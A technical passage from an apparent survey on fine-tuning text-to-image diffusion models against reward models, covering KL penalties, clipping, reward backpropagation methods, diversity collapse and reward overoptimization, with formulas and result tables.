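Training maximizes the smaller of $\rho_t A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A$. Once the ratio has moved by $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. But the next round uses new images generated by the updated model, so the ratio starts again from 1. Clipping therefore limits how much the model changes in each round, but not how far it ends up from the base model.

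Clipping is still important for stability. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains the generator to predict the difference in reward between two images from their denoising paths. In a comparison with DDPO, both methods were unstable without clipping, and PRDP's images quickly turned into meaningless noise even though it has a KL penalty built in. Clipping can also fail. *GRPO-Guard* (Liu, He and Li) found that the average ratio in Flow-GRPO drifts below 1 during training, so a clipping range centred on 1 no longer restrains the updates as intended.

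Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because each round starts from the improved model. Deng and colleagues trained one model on 51,200 images from the base model, and another on images it generated itself during training. The second matched the first after about ten rounds of 512 images and kept improving.

Divergence can also grow without any gain in reward. When Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward, the average HPSv2 score fell from 0.269 to 0.246 on the training prompts and from 0.275 to 0.209 on unseen prompts for photographs. They suspect that each prompt came up too rarely, about five times, for DDPO to estimate its average reward. If so, noisy updates alone can make a generator worse. This run didn't overoptimize the reward, because the HPSv2 score itself fell.

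We can compare what reinforcement learning does with the least divergence its reward gain requires. In the run by He and colleagues described earlier, GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95 without a penalty. If we treat these scores as pass rates, the average KL divergence must be at least

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.63}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.37}\approx 0.29\ \text{nats}.$$

The true minimum is higher because some prompts have very low pass rates and need several nats each. Even so, much of the divergence probably had nothing to do with passing the test. A generator that only produced more of the base model's passing images would have kept their backgrounds and overall quality, but in the run HPSv3 and diversity both fell sharply.

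### Why a penalized run can miss the reward-tilted distribution

In theory, a KL penalty leads to the reward-tilted distribution from the introduction. Fan and colleagues penalize the path KL instead of the output KL. If training could change everything about the path, the best path distribution would be the base model's, reweighted by $\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)$, and its finished images would still follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly.

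But training leaves the starting noise alone. A reward-tilted sampler would start more often from noise that tends to lead to good images, whereas the trained model still draws ordinary Gaussian noise. It can only do its best from each starting array separately, which gives

$$p(x_{0:T}) = p_{\text{base}}(x_{0:T})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)-V_T(x_T)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $V_T$ is the soft value of the starting noise. The extra term is known as the value-function bias.

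The parrot example gives an idea of its size. Suppose the base model produces a vivid parrot 19% of the time from half of the starting arrays and 1% of the time from the other half, for an average of 10%. At a temperature of 0.25, the reward-tilted distribution contains 86% vivid parrots, and 88% of its paths start from the better half. With ordinary starting noise, the best penalized model produces vivid parrots 93% of the time from the better half and 36% from the other, or 64% overall. Its path KL is 1.14 nats, while an ideal method could reach the same 64% with 0.86 nats.

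The bias disappears if all starting arrays have the same soft value. This happens when the sampler adds so much fresh noise that the finished image no longer depends on the starting array. The bias is largest when the sampler adds very little noise.

Fixed starting noise also limits Deng and colleagues' method. They prove that a model with zero prediction error samples paths from the reward-tilted distribution. But when the starting noise is fixed, the error can be zero only if every starting array has the same soft value, so in general the method can only approximate that distribution.

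Fan and colleagues leave out part of the penalty's gradient to save computation, so their training updates also don't exactly match the objective they set out to maximize. The omitted part would discourage steps that lead to latents where the trained and base models disagree more. They found that the simpler penalty worked well.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO divide rewards by their standard deviation $s$ within each group, so a penalty weight of $\beta$ acts like a temperature of $\beta s$. As training makes the scores in a group more alike, $s$ falls and the same penalty weight restrains the model less relative to the reward. Small differences in score, which are more likely to be errors in the reward model, then count for as much as large ones did at the start.

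A limited model may also drop some kinds of image, because the penalized objective minimizes the same $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ that Kim and colleagues blamed for the missing clusters in their two-dimensional test. For example, the target might be two equal clusters centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, while the model can only produce a single bell curve. A curve that matches one cluster and ignores the other has a divergence of 0.69 nats. A curve with the same mean and variance as the whole target has a divergence of about 3.7 nats, because it puts many points in the empty space between the clusters. Image generators are far more flexible than a bell curve, so the example exaggerates the effect.

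### Tests with and without the penalty

Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise ImageReward on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", with and without a KL penalty. The penalized model reached both a high ImageReward and a high aesthetic score. Scores were averaged over 50 images per model. Without the penalty, training could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. This is useful early evidence, but it covers only one prompt, and human raters didn't compare the two versions.

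They also trained with the penalty on larger sets of prompts:

| Training prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 MS-COCO captions | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 DrawBench prompts | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

Penalized training can therefore raise the reward without lowering the aesthetic score. But the experiment had no unpenalized run for comparison, and its penalty was weaker than in the single-prompt experiments. ImageReward rose by less than half a point, so the aesthetic score might not have fallen without the penalty either.

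The penalty also worked better in reinforcement learning than in supervised training on a fixed set of images from the base model, where it reduced some of the damage but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning applying the penalty to images that the current model produces, including any new kinds of failure.

Deng and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, which is easy to exploit because it doesn't depend on the prompt. They used the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO, which had no penalty, ended up producing similar images for all the prompts, whichever animal was named. PRDP with a penalty weight of 0.1 did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With a weight of 10, PRDP still improved the aesthetic score substantially over the base model, with no loss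 of prompt alignment as measured by HPSv2 and PickScore, which do depend on the prompt.

Comparing the two PRDP runs is more informative than the comparison with DDPO because the two runs differ only in penalty weight. They show that a strong penalty can prevent severe collapse. But the strongly penalized run may have gained less reward, and Deng and colleagues didn't compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the weakly penalized run at the same aesthetic score.

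In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a comparison. Their method trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised latent, then uses that network's gradient, rather than a policy gradient, to train the generator at every step. They trained versions with and without a penalty and computed FID between each model's images and the base model's separately for each prompt, so pooling images across prompts can't hide a collapse.

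In a plot of FID against reward, the penalized model stayed closest to the base model as the reward rose. Models without the penalty tended to produce low-fidelity images at high rewards. The penalty directly discourages distance from the base model, so a lower FID is partly expected. Evidence that people also preferred the penalized model's images at equal reward would be more convincing.

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the aesthetic score, PickScore or ImageReward, with HPSv2 as a held-out reward. Without a penalty, HPSv2 scores often fell as training went on, especially when the reward was the aesthetic score. The penalized model kept the highest HPSv2 score, but its target reward rose only modestly, so part of its advantage may come from weaker optimization.

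### KL weights and KL values

None of these three tests includes a KL divergence in nats for the trained models. Fan and colleagues report ImageReward and aesthetic scores, Deng and colleagues report reward scores, and Dai and colleagues report reward scores and FID. The penalty weights can't substitute for KL measurements because their units vary.

Deng and colleagues' equations add up the log ratios over all the denoising steps, so a weight of 10 would be a temperature of 10 aesthetic points per nat. Their published code averages over the 50 steps instead, which lowers the effective temperature to 0.2. The code may also average over the 16,384 numbers in the latent, which would make the temperature far lower still. In their small-scale runs on HPSv2, they clipped the log ratio of each step to a change of one millionth per round. If the clipping held exactly, 100 rounds of 50 steps would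 make a path at most 0.5% more likely, which can't explain a rise in HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.347. Clipping doesn't hold exactly, but the mismatch suggests this additional averaging.

If so, a weight of 10 is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.00001, and the limit on KL divergence is about 82,000 nats per aesthetic point gained. The penalty could still have slowed the run enough to preserve the animals, but it would hardly restrict where a much longer run could end up.

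VARD's penalty is the squared distance between the trained model's next latent and the base model's. Dai and colleagues point out that its gradient is $2\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient of the per-step KL divergence. The penalty per nat is therefore weakest at the steps that add the least noise. A shift that adds one nat when $\sigma_t$ is 0.1 is penalized a hundredth as much as one that adds one nat when $\sigma_t$ is 1.

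For Flow-GRPO, a KL value depends on how much noise the training sampler adds. In the simplified form that Liu, He and Li give, a step of length $\Delta t$ has variance $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$, so a change in the predicted velocity contributes

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\|^2\,\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

As with gradient guidance, path KLs from samplers with different noise schedules are not comparable. The path KL from training also doesn't measure how much the images have changed if users generate them with the deterministic sampler. A useful report would give the sampler's noise schedule and state whether the KL is summed or averaged over steps and latent dimensions.

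### Noise that the reward model may mistake for texture

The training noise may itself lead to reward hacking. If a sampler adds more noise than the schedule allows for, some of it remains as grain in the finished image. A reward model might treat that grain as fine texture and score the image higher, and training would then increase the grain.

For example, suppose the latent should contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 after a certain step. If a sampler reduced the existing noise to 0.1 and then added fresh noise of 0.06, the total would be $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.06^2}\approx 0.117$, or 17% too much. It should instead reduce the existing noise to 0.08 before adding the fresh noise, since $\sqrt{0.08^2+0.06^2}=0.1$.

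Liu, He and Li list a coefficients-preserving sampler, CPS, that keeps the proportions of noise and signal correct. They credit it with less exploitation of sampling artifacts and steadier training. This supports the idea that excess noise contributes to reward hacking, but it doesn't show that reward models score grainy images higher. Grain would also build up if it had no effect on the reward, which might explain the noisy images that He and colleagues got from training on GenEval. A simple test would be to add a little grain to clean images and check whether PickScore or HPS goes up.

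### Does the penalty only slow training down?

One objection to the KL penalty is that it does nothing that stopping earlier wouldn't do. In an idealized case this is correct. Imagine an unpenalized optimizer that can change the probability of each image independently, and that raises an image's log probability at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After training for a time $s$, its distribution is

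$$p_s(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\big(s\,r(x)\big).$$

This is the reward-tilted distribution with temperature $1/s$. The optimizer passes through every reward-tilted distribution in turn, and a penalty only determines where it stops.

Real training changes weights that all images share. An update that makes parrots more vivid may also simplify their backgrounds or make dogs look like parrots. The reward may not measure these side effects, so nothing in unpenalized training reverses them, and random errors in the updates can accumulate in the same way. A KL penalty counteracts these changes, so it can let a model reach a given reward with less damage than an unpenalized run would cause. Stopping an unpenalized run early can't achieve this.

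The evidence weakly favors this reply. VARD's FID curves support it, and after training on HPSv2, the penalized model scored slightly higher on unseen prompts than the unpenalized one (0.3589 against 0.3575). If the penalty only slowed training, we would expect a lower score. But the difference is under 2% of the improvement over the base model's 0.2695, and a different random seed might reverse it.

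A KL penalty can also hold back changes that people want, because it penalizes them as much as an equally large divergence toward oversaturated images. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tends to draw whiskey because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. Fan and colleagues trained it to draw flowers, which raised ImageReward from −0.52 to 1.12. If 19 in 20 of the base model's images had shown whiskey, switching entirely to flowers would require a KL divergence of at least 3.0 nats.

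### Diversity collapse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that loss of diversity is inherent in this kind of training, not just a result of bad reward models. As the temperature approaches zero, the reward-tilted distribution concentrates on the single image with the highest reward. They found that the images covered a steadily smaller region of feature space during training.

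Their argument assumes that one image has the highest reward. A pass-or-fail reward has no single best image, and its reward-tilted distribution approaches the base model's distribution over passing images, which preserves their variety. The objective therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity in models trained on GenEval. Noisy updates and shared weights probably contribute too.

Liu and colleagues also explain why a penalty may fail to restore what training has lost. The model learns only from images it currently generates. If it now draws vivid parrots 99.9% of the time, a group of 16 images has only a 1.6% chance of including a muted one. The penalty would strongly favour a muted image, but most updates include none, so the penalty is much better at preventing a collapse than at reversing it.

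The DRIFT method changes training in three places. It generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps a group of similar ones, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate the update. It adds random noise to the prompt's vectors, mostly in the early steps, to encourage different compositions. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group.

DRIFT produced 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at the same reward alignment, and 14% to 56% better alignment at the same diversity. It also kept more diversity than GRPO with a KL penalty at equal reward. This suggests the penalty doesn't give the best available trade-off between reward and diversity.

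The diversity bonus in DRIFT probably changes the optimal policy, although Liu and colleagues state that it does not. They define the bonus as a series of step-to-step changes in diversity, which add up to a multiple of the finished image's diversity. Adding that total to the reward favours images that differ from the rest of their group, so it will generally change which policy is best. A diversity bonus arguably should do this, but it means that DRIFT partly optimizes a different objective.

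### Alternatives to a fixed penalty

Another recent method, *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, He and Li), applies a stronger KL penalty in the early denoising steps, when the composition takes shape, and a weaker one in the later steps. It also clusters the images for each prompt by content and gives a larger bonus to images in small clusters. Diversity rose by 13% to 18% with no loss of quality.

The method from He and colleagues penalizes only images whose reward seems unreliable, and gradually updates the reference model that the penalty uses. This lets the generator keep improving where the reward is trustworthy. But once the reference model changes, a small penalty no longer means the generator is close to the original base model.

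DDRL, another method in the survey, replaces the usual penalty with $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of a fixed image collection. This divergence becomes very large if the model stops producing some kind of image in the collection. The examples come from the collection rather than the current model, so in the parrot example, a collection with muted parrots would keep training the model to draw them even after it had stopped. The collection has to be good, though, because the penalty also preserves its dull and clumsy images.

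Some newer methods avoid the stochastic sampler. *DiffusionNFT* generates finished images, sorts them into better and worse ones, and uses noised copies of both to train the model toward the better ones and away from the worse. Liu, He and Li report that it is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps. Such a method doesn't produce the step-by-step probabilities used to compute Flow-GRPO's path KL, so measuring its divergence requires a separate calculation.

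## What does backpropagating the reward into the weights do to divergence and image quality?

Reward backpropagation raises the score much faster than reinforcement learning, and the basic method doesn't limit how far the generator moves from the base model. Images usually improve at first, but with longer training they take on the colours and textures the reward model scores highly, and different seeds begin to give nearly the same picture. Several remedies preserve more variety by leaving the early denoising steps mostly or entirely to the base model.

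### Passing the gradient back

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced a method called DRaFT, which maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[r(G_\theta(x_T,c),\,c)\big],$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_T$ is the starting noise and $G_\theta$ is the whole process of denoising and decoding. After the reward model has scored an image, the computer works backwards. It calculates how the score changes with each pixel, how the pixels change with the latent, and how the latent changes with the network's prediction at each of the 50 denoising steps. Every step uses the same weights, so the contributions from all the steps add up to a single update.

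Storing every intermediate value would take too much memory, so Clark and colleagues keep only the latents and recompute the rest. They also freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer that computed $W_0x$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are the thin added matrices. The gradient also passes through the decoder, whose weights stay fixed.

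Most methods of this kind backpropagate through only part of the sampling process. DRaFT-K uses only the last $K$ steps. DRaFT-LV uses only the last step, but it also makes two newly noised copies of the finished latent and includes the gradients from denoising them, which reduces the variance of the update. ReFL, introduced in the same paper as the ImageReward model, stops at a random step near the end of sampling, predicts the clean image in one step, and backpropagates through that prediction alone. AlignProp computes gradients through randomly chosen steps, according to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024).

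### What truncation changes

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates with each version and tested it on the HPSv2 benchmark:

| Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| no training | 0.2695 |
| all 50 | 0.3033 |
| last 30 | 0.3116 |
| last 10 | 0.3431 |
| last 5 | 0.3500 |
| last 1 | 0.3467 |
| last 1, with extra noised copies (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 |
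| one random late step (ReFL) | 0.3427 |

Only the full gradient is exact for the whole sampling process, yet it gives the smallest gain, probably because the chain rule multiplies one factor per step. If each of fifty factors enlarged the gradient by 20%, together they would enlarge it about 9,000 times. Clark and colleagues did find that gradients exploded as $K$ grew. Clipping them to a small size helped, but the full gradient still gained less.

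A truncated gradient measures only how the late steps could improve the image, mostly in colour and texture. But all the steps share the same weights, so the update changes the early steps too. When Clark and colleagues switched on the LoRA weights for only the last few steps, the images changed little, and a substantial change required using them for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. So training the last step alone can alter an image's composition, even though the gradient contains no information about whether the change helps.

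### DRaFT's collapse

Like Deng and colleagues, Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts. Their method, DRaFT, raised the score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. The pictures improved at first, but every method compared eventually produced very similar high-scoring images.

Randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training didn't prevent the collapse, even when 95% of them were off. Rewarding images in the same batch for looking different from each other increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

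Training on preference rewards caused milder problems. A model trained this way sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score to 0.2875, a gain less than a quarter as large as the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. The two scores usually agree closely, so much of the gain from training on HPSv2 may be specific to that score rather than an improvement people would notice.

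AlignProp's random truncation might help because it lets some updates reach the earlier steps, where the sampler determines the composition. But it doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) reports that training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with AlignProp reduced PickScore to slightly below the base model's.

### Do exact gradients find adversarial images?

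Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. Exact gradients are very good at finding such changes. Suppose we change a latent of $d$ numbers by a small step of length $\rho$. A step along the gradient raises the reward by about $\rho\|\nabla r\|$, while a random step of the same length typically shifts it by only $\rho\|\nabla r\|/\sqrt d$. For the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion latent, that is 128 times less. Even the best of a million random steps would raise the reward by less than 4% as much as one gradient step.

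A method that uses only scores would therefore rarely find such a direction by chance, although reinforcement learning can approach it slowly by averaging over many images. Reward backpropagation changes shared weights rather than single images, so it can only learn patterns that raise the score across many seeds and prompts.

Backpropagating the reward into a generator's weights can teach it some patterns that fool a classifier. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to draw animals that an image classifier would mislabel, such as a mouse that it would call a cat. The generator kept the animals' shapes mostly unchanged but gave them cat-like textures. However, the generator was rewarded for fooling the classifier, so we can't infer from this result how often training on a preference reward has the same effect.

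Kim and Sim looked for the effect in ordinary training by measuring how sharply the reward drops near each generated image:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x)-r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)\right]\approx\rho\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla r(x)\|.$$

During DRaFT training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, this sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence of causation, because anything that rises steadily during training will correlate negatively with a falling score.

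In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) used ImageReward's gradient to train a generator that needs only two denoising steps, and didn't see the fine-grained noise that other researchers had reported. They applied the reward after compressing a slower model into a fast one, while the others applied it during compression, and they think this explains the difference. They also trained a second network to rank latents as ImageReward would, and updated it as the generator changed. Its gradients produced higher ImageReward scores than ImageReward's own gradients did, which shows that the substitute was easier to optimize against but doesn't show that its images had fewer flaws.

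Much of the visible damage also doesn't look like an adversarial attack. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li et al., 2025) reports that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. A colour cast is a large, simple change that a method could find without the reward's gradient, and DDPO, which doesn't use that gradient, also collapsed on the animal prompts. A model can therefore hack its reward without exact gradients, though they probably speed up the hacking and may add textures that other methods would miss.

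### Is collapse inevitable?

Clark and colleagues blame the collapse on flaws in the reward models. Jena and colleagues, like *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, blame the goal of maximizing an average reward. They prove that without a penalty, the optimal generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image:

$$p^*(x)=\delta(x-x^*),\qquad x^*=\arg\max_x r(x).$$

Any probability given to a lower-scoring image lowers the average reward. If one parrot image scores 8.00 and another 7.99, the optimal generator never draws the second, even if the reward measures human taste perfectly. The proof therefore shows a loss of diversity, though Jena and colleagues call it reward hacking. A flaw in the reward model affects which image scores highest, and so whether the collapsed model draws a good picture.

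The proof also explains why randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor didn't help. Averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward, which has its own maximum.

The result assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that training has no penalty and reaches the optimum, and that the reward isn't flat at its maximum, which rules out pass-or-fail rewards. Real runs stop before the optimum, so the proof describes the limit of unpenalized training but not how quickly training approaches it.

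### Divergence without sampling noise

Clark and colleagues use DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise after the start. As with gradient guidance, only the output KL is useful here. Let $h(z)$ be the starting noise from which the base model would produce the image that the trained model produces from $z$. If both samplers are invertible, the output KL of the latents is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{\|h(z)\|^2-\|z\|^2}{2}-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\right|\right].$$

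The determinant measures how much $h$ stretches or shrinks volume. When many seeds lead to nearly the same image, $h$ squeezes a wide range of noise into a small region, so the determinant approaches zero and the divergence grows without limit. The output KL would therefore reflect this kind of collapse, but it is as hard to calculate here as it is for gradient guidance.

Researchers usually replace the KL divergence with a simpler penalty, the squared difference between the fine-tuned and original models' noise predictions, multiplied by a weight. Clark and colleagues compute it only at the last denoising step. The formula is derived for samplers that add noise. DDIM adds none, so there the penalty measures the distance between predictions rather than KL divergence, and its weight isn't the amount of reward deducted per nat.

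To compare finished models, Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and computed FID against the base model's images. They also measured recall, the share of the base model's images that lie close to the trained model's in a feature space. Their third measure compares only the spread of the two sets,

$$\sum_i\big(\lambda_i-\lambda_i^{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the image features along their main directions, from largest to smallest. A model that turned every photograph into a cartoon could score a perfect zero if its cartoons varied as much as the photographs had. It would do badly on FID, which counts the change of style as well. The spread measure is therefore useful for diversity but can't stand in for KL divergence.

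Distance between weights is another substitute. It is easy to control, but equal distances can have very different effects on the images, depending on which weights change.

### KL penalties, LoRA scaling and annealed guidance

LoRA scaling reduces the effect of training after it has finished. It multiplies the added matrices by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 restores the base model and 1 keeps the trained model. If the noise predictions shift in proportion to this number, setting it to 0.5 cuts the KL of each step of a noisy sampler to a quarter, compared at the same latents.

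Jena and colleagues prove that the scaled weights are the same as those that training with a penalty on distance from the base weights would produce. The proof assumes that the trained model is at an optimum and that the loss is quadratic around it. The quadratic approximation would have to hold all the way back to the base model, which seems unlikely after a long training run.

LoRA scaling needs only one training run, whereas trying each new KL weight takes another. The runs by Jena and colleagues each took 32 GPU-hours, and the best weight depended on the model. With PickScore as the reward, a weight of 10 worked well for SDXL, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. A heavy KL penalty should just keep a model close to the base, so the optimization itself probably failed.

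Neither LoRA scaling nor a KL penalty is better in every case. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as the held-out reward, and found that LoRA scaling worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping. Jena and colleagues compared reward with diversity, and found that LoRA scaling tended to do better for models trained on PickScore, while the KL penalty seemed to do better for models trained on HPSv2. The two groups' HPSv2 results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can score well on a held-out reward while producing little variety.

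Jena and colleagues propose a third option, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which blends the predictions of the two models during sampling:

$$\epsilon=\gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}+(1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_\theta,\qquad \gamma(t)=1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p.$$

With $p=2$, the base model has all the weight at the start, 75% halfway through and none at the end, so it has most influence while the composition is still forming. In a one-dimensional example with two clusters, Jena and colleagues show that a very noisy point can still end up in either cluster, while a less noisy one has already settled into one.

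AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either alternative when PickScore was the reward, but its advantage was smaller with HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and over 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG's images to DRaFT's for both diversity and quality. The study used DRaFT without regularization, so it doesn't show that people would prefer AIG to LoRA scaling.

AIG also depends on there being a high-scoring image close to each kind of picture the base model makes. Jena and colleagues think this is usually true for changes in style but may not be for changes in the number or position of objects. For example, if the base model has already laid out four apples, the later steps may not be able to add a fifth.

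### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim's remedy, RSA-FT, is to optimize the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each image. To a first approximation this is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|,$$

which penalizes images where the reward is steep. In practice, they shift the finished image slightly in the direction that lowers its score and use the gradient from there. They do the same with the generator's weights. RSA-FT doesn't require retraining the reward model, and it works with any of the methods above.

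Their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on HPSv2 and tested on the HPSv2 benchmark prompts, include these:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.13 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
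| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

Every score rises, including the target, so RSA-FT's advantage doesn't come simply from optimizing less. But the large gain for AlignProp may be due more to a weak baseline than to RSA-FT. AlignProp and DRaFT-LV barely raised their target reward in these runs, perhaps because the learning rate was a tenth of the one Clark and colleagues used in their large runs. The improvement over ReFL, the strongest of these baselines, is much smaller. None of these scores measures diversity.

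### Rewarding a difference

Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, changes what the reward measures. In a CLIP-style reward, the score is proportional to $f(x)^\top C$, where $f(x)$ represents the image and $C$ represents the text. SRPO scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted quality added (such as realism) and one with an unwanted quality. It then maximizes the difference:

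$$r(x)=f(x)^\top(C_1-C_2).$$

If the reward model gives reddish images extra points under both versions, the extra points cancel. Much of the reward for matching the prompt probably cancels too, since both versions describe the same picture.

Thirteen trained annotators and experts judged images for 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage rated excellent:

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
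|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base) | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

ReFL raised HPSv2.1 while people rated fewer of its images excellent, so by human judgment it overoptimized. SRPO left HPSv2.1 unchanged and greatly improved the human ratings. But unlike the other methods, SRPO was trained for realism, one of the qualities the annotators rated, so the comparison tests the choice of reward as much as the training method.

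Direct-Align is the part of SRPO that makes the early denoising steps trainable. It adds known noise to a finished image, removes most of it exactly, and has the network predict only the small remainder. Shen and colleagues suspect that training only the late steps encourages reward hacking. But a model trained using Direct-Align with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward got fewer "excellent" ratings than the base model, so training the early steps isn't enough by itself.

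### Using the trained model only at the end

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) takes the reasoning behind AIG further by switching abruptly from the base model to the trained one. Until the switch, the latent follows the base model's distribution exactly. Features already fixed by then, such as the composition or misshapen limbs that later steps can't repair, therefore appear as often as they do under the base model.

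With ordinary ReFL, the trained model has to run for many steps to improve the images much. ImageReFL therefore trains it specifically for the final steps. It adds noise to a real photograph, has the model denoise it, and backpropagates the reward through the last step. It also includes the ordinary denoising loss and, on every fourth update, a standard ReFL update. Sorokin and colleagues report these results for SDXL with HPSv2.1 as the reward:

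| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 0.233 |
| ReFL for the last 20 of 40 steps | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL for the last 5 of 40 steps | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 |

Most of the extra diversity comes from the switch, since ordinary ReFL with a switch produces slightly more varied images than ImageReFL. ImageReFL's training mainly improves the held-out rewards. Sorokin and colleagues also report FID, but they measure it against photographs. A model could improve that score by moving away from the base model, so it doesn't show how far training moved the outputs.

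Twenty participants compared ImageReFL with ordinary ReFL. For the SDXL models trained on HPSv2.1, ImageReFL's win rate was 68.5% on diversity and 72.3% on attractiveness. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same reward, its win rate was 74.0% on diversity but 45.9% on attractiveness, so the extra variety may have made the images slightly less appealing.

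## Does the same KL divergence mean the same overoptimization?

Two generators at the same KL divergence from the base model can be overoptimized by very different amounts. In experiments on language models, KL divergence predicted true quality well within a single method but poorly across methods. For image generators, nobody seems to have plotted human votes or a held-out score against measured KL divergence for several methods, so we don't know how well the language model results apply to images.

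### Overoptimization curves from language models

Researchers usually compare methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, as Beirami and colleagues note, because they expect a model close to the base model to keep most of its abilities. The best evidence for this practice comes from text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those comparisons, optimized a language model against each proxy, and recorded the gold score during optimization.

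Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the gain over the base model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants $\alpha$ (not the temperature here) and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves to data. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the gains erode. Larger proxy reward models had smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimization before quality fell.

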